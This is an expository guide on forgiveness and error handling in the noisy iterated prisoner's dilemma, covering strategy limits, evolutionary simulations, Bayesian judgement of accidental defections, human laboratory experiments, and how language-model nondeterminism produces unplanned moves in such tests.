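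Glynatsi, Nowak and Hilbe (2024), in *Conditional cooperation with longer memory*, studied players who respond to their partner's last n moves and asked how forgiving such a player can be before a partner would gain by defecting. Their clearest results are for the donation game, a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating lowers the player's own payoff by c and raises the partner's by b.

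For players who count their partner's defections over the last n rounds, the rule is simple. After k defections, the player may cooperate with a probability of at most

1 − (k/n) × (c/b).

With a cost of 2 and a benefit of 3 (c/b = 2/3), a player who remembers one round can forgive a defection at most one time in three. For a single defection, the limit rises to two times in three for a player who remembers two rounds, and seven in nine for one who remembers three. A longer memory allows more forgiveness of a single defection because the player can still respond more harshly when defections accumulate. After two defections in the last two rounds, the limit is back at one in three.

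Tit-for-two-tats fails this test at any cost and benefit, because its users always forgive an isolated defection and the formula never permits forgiving every time. The alternating partner exploits this weakness.

The limits cap how much a player can forgive before deliberate defection against it becomes profitable. They don't determine how much forgiveness is useful, since plain tit-for-tat satisfies all of them but does not recover from errors. With a longer memory, a player can forgive an accident more often at the same level of safety.

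### The price of forgiveness

Playing against a partner who always defects is the simplest test of how much a rule loses by forgiving. The table shows both this loss and the benefit of forgiving. The first two columns of figures are for pairs of players using the same rule, and the last two are for an error-free game against a partner who always defects.

| Rule | Rounds from one error to renewed mutual cooperation | Average with a copy, 5% errors | Own average against always defect | Average of the player who always defects |
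|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 1 | 2.95 | 0 | 5 |
| Tit-for-two-tats | 1 | 2.94 | 1, after two rounds at 0 | 1, after two rounds at 5 |
| Contrite tit-for-tat | 2 | 2.90 | 1, after one round at 0 | 1, after one round at 5 |
| Generous tit-for-tat (q = 1/3) | 3 on average | 2.86 | 0.67 | 2.33 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 2 | 2.78 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Tit-for-tat | Only after another error | 2.25 | 1, after one round at 0 | 1, after one round at 5 |
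| Grim trigger | Never | 1.15 | 1, after one round at 0 | 1, after one round at 5 |

A player can score at most 1 point a round against constant defection. Plain tit-for-tat, contrite tit-for-tat and grim trigger all score this in every round after one bad round. A generous player scores a third of a point less per round because it keeps forgiving deliberate defections.

Against a partner that keeps defecting, win-stay, lose-shift loses more points per round than any other rule that ever retaliates. When the player cooperates and the partner defects, the player earns 0 and switches to defection. In the next round it earns 1, which also counts as a loss, so it switches back to cooperation and the partner exploits it again, as happens every second round. Brembs notes the same alternation.

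Without errors, a player who always defects against win-stay, lose-shift earns 5 and 1 in turn, an average of 3, which is the same as each of two cooperators earns. With errors, the defector does better than they do. At an error rate of 5 per cent, it averages 2.93 points, while two players using win-stay, lose-shift average 2.78 each.

Learning programs discovered this for themselves in Mahadew and Shock's *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise* (2026). The programs played games of 5,000 rounds against win-stay, lose-shift, with the same payoffs and error rates from 0 to 25 per cent. At every rate above zero, mutual cooperation collapsed, but the programs' scores stayed high because they had learned to defect continuously and collect 5 points every second round. A tester who looked only at scores would have missed the collapse.

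A rule is evolutionarily stable if no other rule can spread once everybody uses it. Whether win-stay, lose-shift is stable in this sense depends on the payoffs. Boerlijst and colleagues give the condition as T + δP < R + δR, where δ is the continuation probability. With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, δ would have to be greater than 1, which is impossible. If the temptation payoff T is 3.5 instead, a δ above 1/4 is enough. Contrite tit-for-tat is evolutionarily stable whatever the payoffs, provided errors in carrying out moves are possible but rare.

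### Which rules spread when errors are common to all

The table doesn't show which of these rules would survive in a mixed population of cooperators, retaliators and exploiters. Since the early 1990s, researchers have studied this with simulations in which rules spread or die out depending on how well they score.

Nowak and Sigmund's *Tit for tat in heterogeneous populations* (1992), as Brembs describes it, started with 100 rules in equal numbers. Each rule consisted of two probabilities, one for cooperating after the other player cooperated and one for cooperating after it defected. Ninety-nine of the rules were random, and one was close to tit-for-tat, with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01. At first, rules close to always defect spread by exploiting the more generous ones. When the generous rules had nearly disappeared, the defectors mostly met each other and earned little, and the rule close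 to tit-for-tat took over. That rule was needed to drive out the defectors, but it then lost out to one close to generous tit-for-tat, which handled errors better.

A year later the same researchers let players consider their own last move as well. In *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift that outperforms tit-for-tat* (1993), they began with players who cooperated at random half the time and introduced a new random rule every hundred generations on average. Brembs reports that more than 80 per cent of the 40 runs ended with a rule close to win-stay, lose-shift.

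They gave two reasons for its success. Players using it correct occasional mistakes, and they exploit unconditional cooperators by continuing to defect after an accidental defection goes unpunished. The second trait protects the population because it keeps unconditional cooperators from spreading. Generous players do not punish unconditional cooperators, who can therefore multiply until there are enough of them for defectors to return.

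Other simulations had different winners. Boerlijst and colleagues let rules depend on standing, set the error rate at 0.1 per cent, and ran 100 simulations that each started with a population that always defected. With a temptation payoff of 5.5, 79 runs ended with contrite tit-for-tat or close relatives and 21 with Remorse or its relatives. With a temptation payoff of 3.5, 71 ended with the contrite group, 20 with win-stay, lose-shift or similar rules, and 9 with a poor rule whose users alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. With a temptation payoff of 5, the contrite group again won most often.

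A contrite rule could not have won in the 1993 study, because the players could not track standing. Studies therefore disagree about the best rule partly because they let different rules compete. The outcome also depends on the error rate. In another 1993 simulation that Brembs reviews, Nowak and Sigmund put all sixteen memory-one rules with fixed responses into one population. At low error rates the rules' shares rose and fell, sometimes chaotically, whereas at high error rates the defecting rules came to dominate.

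Longer memory can also help. In simulations by Glynatsi and colleagues, remembering more rounds raised the average level of cooperation when players could respond to the order of their partner's past moves, but not when they could only count defections.

The most recent large study is *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (Nowak, 2026). In many of its runs, every player had at least a 0.01 per cent chance of making the move its rule did not call for. In populations of 100 with few new rules arriving, payoffs stayed low in many versions of the prisoner's dilemma. In populations of 1,000, where one player in a hundred tried a random new rule in each generation, players who remembered one round reached the maximum payoff in every version. Players who remembered two rounds reached it in all four types of game in the study, and in games that reward steady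 cooperation they settled on rules that never defect first and can correct mistakes.

Nowak also finds that cooperation usually breaks down after players drift, through many small and harmless-looking changes, towards rules that are too lenient, which allows defectors to spread. A large population with a steady supply of new rules drifts more slowly because it contains a mixture of strategies. However, his error rate was five hundred times smaller than the 5 per cent in the table, and Brembs's account of the earlier work suggests that frequent errors favour defectors.

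## Judging whether a defection was an accident

A player using generous tit-for-tat forgives a third of all defections, whether its partner has cooperated for two hundred rounds or defected in most of them. But a defection is more likely to be an accident if the partner has nearly always cooperated, and Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability after new evidence, gives how much more likely. A tester can use it to work out how much forgiveness the evidence justified when a model retaliated.

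### One observed defection

Suppose the error rate is 5 per cent, and agent A thinks before the round that there is a 90 per cent chance that agent B intends to cooperate. B then defects. Either B meant to cooperate and slipped, which had a probability of 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.045, or B meant to defect and did, which had a probability of 0.10 × 0.95 = 0.095. The chance that the defection was an accident is therefore 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.095), or about 32 per cent.

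If p is A's prior (the probability of cooperative intent before A sees the move), the general formula is

P(accident, given a defection) = εp / [εp + (1 − ε)(1 − p)].

If the prior probability that the partner meant to cooperate is 97 per cent, the probability that the defection was an accident is 63 per cent. Accident and intent are equally likely when the prior is 1 − ε, which is 95 per cent here.

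The rarer errors are, the more trust it takes to excuse a defection. At an error rate of 1 per cent, a player must start out 99 per cent sure that its partner is cooperative for a defection to be as likely an accident as deliberate. If it starts out 97 per cent sure, the chance of an accident is only 25 per cent. A player that underestimates the error rate will therefore retaliate too often, even if it judges its partner correctly. This is one reason it can matter whether a language model is told in its prompt that its partner can err.

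A prior that high also takes time to build. A player that starts out treating every cooperation rate as equally likely needs about twenty rounds of unbroken cooperation before its prior passes 95 per cent. A model that retaliates in round 5 of a ten-round test may therefore be drawing the right conclusion from what it has seen.

Knowing whether a defection was probably an accident isn't enough to choose the best response. If the partner is known to use tit-for-tat and enough rounds remain, cooperating is the better reply even to a deliberate defection. A deliberate defection may also be retaliation for an accident on the player's own side.

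### Learning a partner's habits

*Accident or Intention* (Au and Nau, 2006) describes a program called the Derived Belief Strategy (DBS), which judges whether a defection was an accident by waiting to see what happens next. It starts by assuming that its partner uses tit-for-tat, then works as follows.

1. It tracks what the partner does after each of the four outcomes CC, CD, DC and DD. If the partner has made the same move on each of the last few occasions, the program adopts a firm rule, such as "cooperates after CC". Au and Nau's illustration uses three occasions.
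2. If the partner breaks a firm rule, the program keeps the rule for the time being and starts counting violations. A single move that fits the rule resets the count to zero.
3. If the count passes a threshold, the program concludes that the partner has changed and learns new rules. The threshold was 4 in the version that performed best.
4. Throughout, the program picks its own moves by searching several rounds ahead, on the assumption that the partner will follow the current rules.

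A running average of the partner's moves would be simpler, but it swings too far when errors come close together, which is likely to happen at some point in a long game. With a 10 per cent error rate, a 200-round game has an 84 per cent chance of containing errors in two consecutive rounds and a 16 per cent chance of containing three in a row.

DBS also has to handle errors in its own moves. Au and Nau point out in their longer account that neither player in their version of the game learns when an error has changed its own move. If an error turns A's cooperation into a defection and B retaliates, the retaliation looks unprovoked to A. DBS treats a short retaliation like any other brief departure from the rules and waits for it to pass.

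The drawback of waiting is that a partner that plays tit-for-tat but occasionally defects on purpose looks the same as one that makes mistakes. Au and Nau call the deliberate defector a "hypocrite" and admit that DBS cannot distinguish the two. They also suggest that a statistical test would work better than a simple count.

Hutter (2023), in *Balancing Cooperativeness and Adaptiveness in the (Noisy) Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, built a test for accidental defections into a rule called Longterm TFT. The player begins with tit-for-tat. Once it has cooperated at least five times, it counts how often the partner defected after one of those cooperations, and goes on cooperating as long as the count is less than two standard deviations above the number expected from errors alone. At a 5 per cent error rate, that allows 2 defections after 20 cooperations, 9 after 100 and 63 after 1,000. The tolerated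 share falls from 10 per cent to 6.3 per cent, so a partner who passes off deliberate defections as errors gains less per round as the game goes on. The rule uses the moves that were actually made, so it doesn't count the partner's retaliation for the player's own accidental defections. But the player must be able to see those moves and must know or estimate the error rate.

### How DBS did in tournaments

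Au and Nau entered nine versions of DBS in the noisy category of a 2005 competition, which had 165 entrants, 200 rounds per game and a 10 per cent error rate. Seven finished in the top ten. The best came third, behind two programs whose designers had also entered 19 helper programs to give them points. The table compares that version with two simpler rules. The rank and average score cover games against the whole field, while the last two columns cover only games against the 105 programs that did not belong to teams with helpers.

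| Program | Rank | Average score per game | Both cooperated | It cooperated, partner defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBS (best version) | 3 | 408.0 | 54% | 15% |
| Tit-for-two-tats | 30 | 388.4 | 55% | 20% |
| Tit-for-tat | 33 | 388.2 | 33% | 20% |

DBS kept up as much mutual cooperation as tit-for-two-tats while partners exploited it less often. This is the strongest evidence for the method, because the gap in scores is only about 5 per cent.

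DBS had mixed results in later tournaments. It was the clear winner at a 5 per cent error rate in *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017), and Hutter found it the strongest existing strategy against 239 others at error rates from 1 to 10 per cent. But *Properties of Winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Strategies* (2020), which covers 45,686 simulated tournaments, reports that DBS ranked highly only in the ones without errors.

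Part of the explanation may be that rankings depend heavily on which strategies compete and how often errors occur. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, ran 272 strategies against each other. Without errors, the highest-placed program from Axelrod's 1980s tournament came 16th, one place behind DBS, but at a 5 per cent error rate the highest-placed of the old programs came third. A high rank in one noisy tournament is therefore weak evidence that a way of judging defections will work elsewhere.

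### Treating intentions as hidden

Mahadew and Shock compared two learning programs to see what inferring intentions adds. One program assumes the recorded moves were intended. The other infers both players' intentions from the recorded moves, which it treats as imperfect evidence. At a 5 per cent error rate, the second program's model gives a 90.25 per cent chance that both recorded moves match the players' intentions, a 4.75 per cent chance for each player that only that player's move is wrong, and a 0.25 per cent chance that both are wrong.

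Both programs learn by counting how the partner responds, and both choose moves partly for points and partly to find out more about the partner. When the researchers made them choose for points alone, neither program reached more than 20 per cent mutual cooperation with tit-for-tat once there were errors. Only the inferring program was given the true error rate, which the researchers acknowledge gives it an informational advantage as well as a structural one.

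The inferring program plans several rounds ahead, so Mahadew and Shock extend the calculation for one defection to a window of h rounds. They compare two explanations. In the first, the partner meant to cooperate in all h rounds, which has a prior probability of pʰ, and every defection was an error. In the second, the partner meant to defect throughout, and every cooperation was an error. The largest number of defections for which the first explanation remains more likely is

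k* = ½ × ( h + ln[pʰ/(1 − pʰ)] / ln[(1 − ε)/ε] ), rounded down.

With a five-round window, an error rate of 5 per cent and p = 0.954, the value the program had learned after 500 rounds with a copy of itself, p⁵ is 0.79, or odds of about 3.8 to 1 in favour of steady cooperative intent. Each recorded cooperation multiplies those odds by 19 (0.95/0.05), and each defection divides them by 19. The odds therefore rise to about 72 to 1 with two defections and three cooperations, but fall to about 1 to 5 with three defections and two cooperations. The formula gives 2.7, so k* is 2.

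With a window of one round, the condition reduces to the break-even prior of 1 − ε. With longer windows, it depends on an extreme alternative hypothesis, that the partner is hostile in every round. If the partner may have meant to defect in only some of the five rounds, the same numbers give a limit of one defection instead of two. Mahadew and Shock report no difference at this error rate, but their comparison lists the simpler limit as 1, which does not follow from their formula. A tester who uses k* as a benchmark should treat it as an upper limit.

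### Against fixed partners

Mahadew and Shock ran 30 games of 5,000 rounds for each condition, with error rates from 0 to 25 per cent in steps of five points. They report that, against tit-for-tat, the inferring program had a consistent advantage over the face-value program. The advantage was small in their shorter tuning runs, which included the settings they later chose for each program. With those settings, the inferring program led by 2.78 points a round to 2.77 at a 5 per cent error rate. At 10 per cent, both averaged 2.57 points, though their rates of mutual cooperation were 63 and 57 per cent respectively.

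Always cooperating with tit-for-tat has a calculated average of 2.81 points at a 5 per cent error rate. Neither program beat this simplest possible response, partly because both had to spend rounds identifying their partner's strategy.

Both programs learned to defect continuously against win-stay, lose-shift, but the inferring program scored slightly less than the other. It was initially more likely to treat defections as accidents and took longer to learn that it could exploit its partner.

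### When both players infer intentions

The inferring program did worst when its partner was a copy of itself. The learned prior in the table is the program's estimate, after 500 rounds, of the probability that its partner will intend to cooperate after a round in which both intended to cooperate.

| Error rate | Break-even prior | Learned prior | Chance of cooperative intent for five rounds | k* | Rounds in which both cooperated |
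|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 95.4% | 79% | 2 | 80% |
| 10% | 90% | 90.7% | 61% | 2 | 60% |
| 15% | 85% | 76.1% | 26% | 2 | 25% |

Two players who always meant to cooperate would both do so in 90, 81 and 72 per cent of rounds at error rates of 5, 10 and 15 per cent. At 15 per cent, the programs therefore lost far more cooperation than the errors account for, and they scored below the face-value program, whose cooperation declined gradually. Near the threshold, the averages combine runs that kept cooperating with runs in which cooperation collapsed.

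The limit k* is the same in all three rows, but the chance that the partner meant to cooperate for five rounds changes. It falls below one half between error rates of 10 and 15 per cent, the same range in which cooperation collapses. The last column matches this chance almost exactly, but Mahadew and Shock caution that three data points cannot establish that the two are equal in general.

The collapse begins when an unlucky run of errors pushes A's estimate of B's intentions below one half, and A defects on purpose. B correctly infers that the defection was deliberate and retaliates. Both programs then add deliberate defections to their counts, which lowers the learned prior and makes the next accident harder to forgive. At error rates of 5 and 10 per cent, the learned prior is less than one percentage point above break-even, which leaves little room for bad luck. Tit-for-tat stops this process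 because it keeps no estimate of its partner's intentions and cooperates again as soon as the partner does.

Two copies of DBS also fail to cooperate. Hutter explains that programs of this type start out forgiving, and the best response to a forgiving partner is to defect. Both copies therefore defect. Each then models the other as a defector, and the best response to a defector is also to defect. This breakdown starts with exploitation, whereas Mahadew and Shock's programs break down through distrust. In both cases, each program treats its partner's behaviour as fixed, although the partner is also adapting. A good result against scripted partners is therefore weak evidence of how two copies of the same model will do together.

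Hutter's fix makes the program return to its forgiving rule whenever adapting to the partner has earned significantly less than that rule did. At a 5 per cent error rate, the scores of two copies of the program fell for the first few dozen rounds and then recovered. The fix slightly reduced the program's tournament performance.

Mahadew and Shock's results suggest that judging more slowly also helps. In their tuning runs at a 5 per cent error rate, two copies of a program both cooperated 82 per cent of the time when they revised their estimates every 50 rounds, and 16 per cent of the time when they revised them every 5 rounds. Starting beliefs mattered most when errors were frequent. At a 15 per cent error rate, the rate of mutual cooperation was 71 per cent for programs that began by expecting reciprocity, 26 per cent for those that began with no opinion, and 14 per cent for those that expected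 defection.

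## How people play when actions go wrong

People usually let a partner's first defection pass when they know that moves can go wrong, but they seldom do in games without errors. The main evidence is the experiment by Fudenberg and colleagues, whose definitions of leniency and forgiveness the earlier sections use. The researchers imposed errors at known rates and recorded what each player had meant to do, so a tester can compare a language model's results with those of human players.

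### The experiment

Between September 2009 and October 2010, 384 people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas in a Harvard laboratory, mostly ten or eleven games each. Each round had a 7/8 chance of being followed by another. After each game, the computer gave every player a new partner, in an order that prevented a player's conduct from affecting later partners. The two choices had the neutral labels A and B. Players earned a dollar for every 30 points and took an average of 1.3 seconds per decision.

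A player who cooperated paid 2 points, and the partner received 3, 4, 5 or 8 points depending on the treatment, so the benefit-to-cost ratio was 1.5, 2, 2.5 or 4. A player who defected paid nothing and gave the partner nothing. At a ratio of 4, two cooperators earned 6 points each, two defectors earned 0, and a lone defector earned 8 while the partner lost 2.

In these four treatments the error rate was 1/8, so an average game of sixteen moves contained two errors. Two other treatments kept the ratio at 4 and lowered the error rate, one to 1/16 and the other to zero. Players knew all these numbers but learned only of their own errors. Both players saw the same moves, unlike in experiments with private signals.

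At a ratio of 1.5, the only equilibrium is for both players to always defect. At the other three ratios there are also cooperative equilibria, in which both players start by cooperating and keep cooperating at least until one of them defects.

### After a partner's defection

The table covers the last four games of each session, when players had some practice.

| Benefit-to-cost ratio | Error rate | Cooperation in round 1 | Cooperation in all rounds | Leniency | Forgiveness |
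|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1/8 | 54% | 32% | 29% | 15% |
| 2 | 1/8 | 75% | 49% | 63% | 18% |
| 2.5 | 1/8 | 79% | 61% | 67% | 33% |
| 4 | 1/8 | 76% | 59% | 66% | 32% |
| 4 | 1/16 | 87% | 82% | 77% | 47% |
| 4 | 0 | 83% | 78% | 42% | 19% |

The leniency column shows how often a player cooperated right after the partner's first defection, when both had cooperated until then. The paper's text gives 17 per cent for the first row, but its table and a later paper by the same researchers give 29. The forgiveness column shows how often players cooperated after defecting in the previous round, if they had opened with cooperation and their partner had defected in a round when they cooperated. This is a share of decisions, not of people, so a player who punishes for three rounds and then cooperates adds two unforgiving decisions and one forgiving one.

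At an error rate of 1/8, players cooperated 49 to 61 per cent of the time where a cooperative equilibrium exists and 32 per cent where none does. Leniency differed most clearly from play without errors, ranging from 63 to 77 per cent in the noisy games with cooperative equilibria and from 13 to 42 per cent in comparable error-free games, including those from two earlier experiments. Forgiveness differed less clearly, at 18 to 33 per cent with an error rate of 1/8 and 6 to 28 per cent without errors. The comparison at a ratio of 4 is cleaner because only the error rate changes, and forgiveness was significantly higher with errors in that comparison.

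Players cooperated 82 per cent of the time when the error rate was 1/16, which is not significantly different from the 78 per cent without errors. They cooperated much less when the error rate was 1/8.

Fudenberg and colleagues call it surprising that leniency was, if anything, greater at the lower error rate. Rarer errors should make a defection look more deliberate, but fewer people in that treatment meant to defect, and a calculation using Bayes' rule suggests that this more than offset the effect of rarer errors. The calculation assumes that players who mean to cooperate in round 1 still mean to in round 2 if nothing has gone wrong, and that players who mean to defect mean to in both rounds. On these assumptions, a defection in round 1 had about a 31 per cent chance of being an accident at either error rate. If the partner had cooperated in round 1, a defection in round 2 had a 76 per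 cent chance of being an accident at an error rate of 1/8 and an 87 per cent chance at 1/16, so it was reasonable to give the partner the benefit of the doubt after a single cooperative move.

Camerer, Dreber and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluating replicability of laboratory experiments in economics*, repeated 18 experiments from two leading economics journals. For each, they tested one central comparison between treatments, with enough participants for at least a 90 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the original size. Eleven, including the experiment by Fudenberg and colleagues, gave a significant result in the same direction as the original. Dreber worked on both that experiment and the replication project. The replication supports the difference between treatments that it tested, but it does not confirm the leniency rates or the estimated strategies.

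### Estimating strategies from moves

The percentages above are averages over people who may have followed different rules. To find out which rules they followed, Fudenberg and colleagues used strategy frequency estimation, a method that Pedro Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette had applied to error-free games.

The researcher starts with a list of candidate strategies. In this study the list had twenty, some from the theoretical literature and some that players described in a questionnaire afterwards. The researcher then assumes that each player follows one of these strategies in all the games analysed, but sometimes chooses the wrong move. These lapses are in addition to the errors that the computer imposes. In the treatment with a ratio of 4 and an error rate of 1/8, the estimated lapse rate was about 9 per cent.

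A strategy's likelihood for each player is then the probability of that player's moves under the strategy. Suppose a player's partner defects once, in round 3 of a five-round game, and the player cooperates throughout. Tit-for-two-tats prescribes all five moves, so its likelihood is 0.91⁵, or 62 per cent. Tit-for-tat prescribes a defection in round 4, so a player following it must have lapsed once, and its likelihood is 0.91⁴ × 0.09, or 6 per cent. Each mismatch lowers a strategy's likelihood about tenfold, and a player makes about thirty decisions in four games.

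Finally, a computer searches for the strategy shares and lapse rate that make the whole group's moves most likely. In symbols, it maximises

Σᵢ ln( Σₛ p(s) × Lᵢ(s) ),

where p(s) is the share of strategy s in the population and Lᵢ(s) is the likelihood of player i's moves under that strategy. Repeating the estimate on 100 random resamplings of the players shows how uncertain the shares are.

The researchers tested the method on simulated players whose strategies they knew. It estimated the share of players using each strategy well, though it could miss strategies used by fewer than 5 per cent. It can also find only the strategies on its list. With the original list of twenty, it classifies a player using generous tit-for-tat as using tit-for-three-tats, because both leave most single defections unpunished. When Fudenberg and colleagues added strategies with random forgiveness, they concluded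 that most of the leniency came from players who looked back further than one round.

### The strategies and what they earned

The next table shows the estimated shares at an error rate of 1/8, for the lowest and highest ratios. The researchers simulated each strategy against every other to calculate the points, which are averages per game against the estimated mixture of players.

| Strategy | Share, ratio 1.5 | Points, ratio 1.5 | Share, ratio 4 | Points, ratio 4 |
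|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 29% | 3.7 | 23% | 21.0 |
| Always cooperate | 0% | −1.3 | 6% | 28.1 |
| Tit-for-tat | 19% | 2.4 | 7% | 29.0 |
| Tit-for-tat after an opening defection | 14% | 2.9 | 0% | 28.8 |
| Tit-for-tat, punishing twice | 6% | 2.9 | 3% | 27.1 |
| Tit-for-two-tats | 5% | 1.5 | 20% | 29.7 |
| Tit-for-two-tats, punishing twice | 0% | 1.9 | 12% | 29.6 |
| Tit-for-three-tats | 1% | 0.9 | 9% | 29.6 |
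| Grim trigger | 14% | 3.0 | 4% | 24.0 |
| Grim trigger after two bad rounds in a row | 6% | 2.4 | 5% | 27.9 |
| Grim trigger after three bad rounds in a row | 6% | 1.8 | 11% | 29.2 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 0% | 0.7 | 0% | 25.4 |

When the benefit-to-cost ratio of cooperating was 4, 63 per cent of players used lenient strategies, which do not punish a single defection, and the highest-earning strategies were among these. When the ratio was 1.5, 18 per cent of players used lenient strategies, and always defecting earned the most.

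Some lenient players were unforgiving. At a benefit-to-cost ratio of 2, 46 per cent of the population played one of the two patient versions of grim trigger, which wait for more than one defection before defecting permanently.

Nobody appears to have used win-stay, lose-shift at any of the four ratios, although it is an equilibrium at a ratio of 4 and had done well in evolutionary simulations. The strategy requires cooperating after mutual defection, which Fudenberg and colleagues had guessed people would find odd. People were also right to avoid it, because it would have earned less than most of the strategies they used.

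At a ratio of 4, tit-for-two-tats earned more than any other strategy in use. A population of such players would not be stable, however, because a partner who defects every second round can exploit them. In the actual mixture of strategies, a player who opened with a defection and then played tit-for-two-tats would have earned 0.2 per cent more than one who played plain tit-for-two-tats, but no one did this.

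Errors make one lenient strategy, grim trigger after two bad rounds, stable at that ratio. In an error-free game, a player facing this strategy could defect in round 1 without being punished. With errors, an accidental defection in round 2 would make a second bad round and end cooperation permanently. The researchers calculate that this risk is enough to deter the opening defection when the error rate is between about 3 and 28 per cent.

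### Why some people always defected

At a ratio of 4, nearly a quarter of players always defected, although this earned them 29 per cent less than tit-for-two-tats. Always defecting is the best strategy for someone who believes everyone else does the same, and a person who never cooperates gets little evidence against that belief. In this treatment, 16 per cent of players defected in more than 85 per cent of their rounds. Across the three treatments with cooperative equilibria, such players were no more likely to start by cooperating after meeting a partner who had done so.

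Errors probably make it harder to correct a mistaken belief about a partner, because a cooperative partner sometimes defects by accident and a hostile one sometimes cooperates. At a ratio of 4, an estimated 5 per cent of players used the strategy "always defect" when the error rate was 1/16, compared with 7 per cent when there were no errors.

### When players can see intentions

In *It's the thought that counts*, Rand, Fudenberg and Dreber (2015) reran the game at ratios of 1.5 and 4. The only change was that players also saw what their partner had meant to do. They compared 128 new participants with players from the earlier experiment.

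| | Errors, intentions hidden | Errors, intentions visible | No errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation, ratio 1.5 | 32% | 60% | 49% |
| Cooperation, ratio 4 | 59% | 75% | 78% |
| Leniency, ratio 1.5 | 29% | 28% | 15% |
| Leniency, ratio 4 | 66% | 55% | 42% |
| Cooperative strategies looking back at most one round, ratio 1.5 | 43% | 74% | 75% |
| Cooperative strategies looking back at most one round, ratio 4 | 43% | 81% | 77% |

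When players could see each other's intentions, cooperation rose to about the level of a game without errors. If a partner's intention and action differed, players responded to the intention 82 per cent of the time. They also used simpler strategies, which suggests that players in the original experiment looked back over many rounds largely to work out what their partner had meant. Arechar, Dreber and colleagues (2017), in *I'm just a soul whose intentions are good*, instead let players state their intentions, and this helped only when cooperation paid well.

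The players who took outcomes into account did so differently at the two ratios. At a ratio of 1.5, about 15 per cent used a strategy that treats accidental defections as deliberate. At a ratio of 4, about 19 per cent used one that does not punish an intended defection if it accidentally came out as cooperation. Neither strategy lowered payoffs much.

### Strategy or kindness

A lenient player may be protecting a profitable partnership or may wish the partner well. *Who Cooperates in Repeated Games* (Dreber, Fudenberg and Rand, 2014) examined these motives with 278 players from the four treatments with an error rate of 1/8. After the last game, each player decided how much of $6 to give to a stranger from a later session, who had no say in the decision.

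Players' generosity towards the stranger did not predict their leniency. It predicted cooperation and forgiveness only at a ratio of 1.5, where players had no selfish reason to cooperate. A large majority rated their own long-term earnings as a stronger motive for cooperating than helping the partner, doing the right thing or not upsetting the partner. Players who were more inclined to attribute an unprovoked defection to error cooperated more, but they were not more generous.

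How much people give in such one-off decisions depends on how the researcher presents them, so the missing correlation is not conclusive. But the differences between treatments also suggest that kindness did not drive leniency. Leniency more than doubled between ratios of 1.5 and 2, when cooperative equilibria appeared. It hardly changed between 2 and 4, although the partner's benefit from each cooperative move doubled, which should have made kind players more lenient.

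Doubt about the partner's intentions cannot fully explain why players overlook defections either. At a ratio of 4, players in games without errors overlooked 42 per cent of first defections, although all of them were deliberate. Players who could see intentions overlooked 55 per cent of first attempts to defect. A selfish player may also overlook a defection, because they lose less from it than from the end of a good partnership.

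### Comparing language models with these players

A tester who wants to use these figures has to reproduce the game that produced them. None of its four payoff sets is 5, 3, 1 and 0. The treatment with a ratio of 2.5 also uses 5 and 3, but two defectors earn 0 and a lone cooperator loses 2. The players also knew the error rate and were told of their own slips, so they could recognise retaliation that they had provoked. An AI agent whose upload failed without an error message cannot recognise such retaliation.

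The players also had more practice than a model that starts every game with an empty context, because the percentages come from the last third of each session. The players' first games may offer a fairer comparison, and Fudenberg and colleagues published their dataset with the article. Most of the players were undergraduates from the Boston area, and they played for money.

The 66 per cent leniency in the experiment is an average over people, some of whom nearly always overlooked a first defection and some of whom never did. One model could produce the same average over many runs by choosing at random each time whether to overlook it. Strategy frequency estimation can help to tell these cases apart, but with a model each run is treated as a player, so the estimated shares describe how the model varies between runs.

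The forgiveness rate does not measure recovery, because it does not show whether the partner also returned to cooperation. A player less lenient than people are can still score well. At a ratio of 4, tit-for-tat earned 29.0 points a game against this mixture of people, only 2 per cent less than the best strategy in use, partly because so many of its partners were lenient. Two copies of tit-for-tat would average a calculated 30.5 points each, whereas two unconditional cooperators would average 42. A model that retaliates at once may therefore do almost as well as the best human players when it plays with people, but lose more than a quarter of the attainable points when it plays with itself.

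## Estimating how often a language model errs by itself

In the Harvard experiment, a computer flipped moves at a known rate. A language model can also depart from its plan for a situation when nobody has added any errors. This section calls these implementation errors, which start in the model, slips. The tester has to measure how often they occur.

Even rare slips matter in long games. By the same calculation as for grim trigger, two agents that each slip in 1 per cent of rounds have an 18 per cent chance of at least one slip in ten rounds and an 87 per cent chance in a hundred. At 0.1 per cent, the chances fall to 2 and 18 per cent. A ten-round test will therefore usually show no slips, even from models that would almost certainly slip over a longer deployment.

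### Where unplanned moves come from

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It scores each candidate token, and the software turns the scores into probabilities and draws a token at random. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains that a setting called temperature controls this draw. At temperature T, a token with score z has a probability proportional to exp(z/T), and at temperature zero the software takes the token with the highest score. If a model gives cooperation a probability of 99 per cent and defection 1 per cent at temperature 1, it will defect about once in a hundred rounds, even if all its reasoning favours cooperation. At temperature 0.5 the odds are squared, and it defects about once in ten thousand rounds.

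A random draw early in the model's reasoning can also lead to a different argument and conclusion. If the model then defects, it is acting on its decision rather than making a slip, but its partner cannot tell the difference.

Setting the temperature to zero does not remove all variation in a model's output. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the last digits of a sum. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) cites work by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab that traces much of the variation to servers processing several users' requests together. The number of requests in a group can change the order of addition, so other people's requests can affect the result. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) adds that the chosen token may change when the two highest scores are close. Processing requests one at a time may not remove the variation either,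 since *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) cites studies in which outputs still differed with temperature zero, fixed random seeds and single requests.

When a firmly cooperative model answers with one letter, this kind of variation is unlikely to make it defect, because the probabilities of the two letters are not close to a tie. A long chain of reasoning has many more places where a tie can occur. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) measured the variation in two models from 2024 at temperature zero. Distinct outputs made up about 24 per cent of runs for GPT-4o mini and 9 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B. Two differently worded replies can contain the same move, so these figures are not slip rates.

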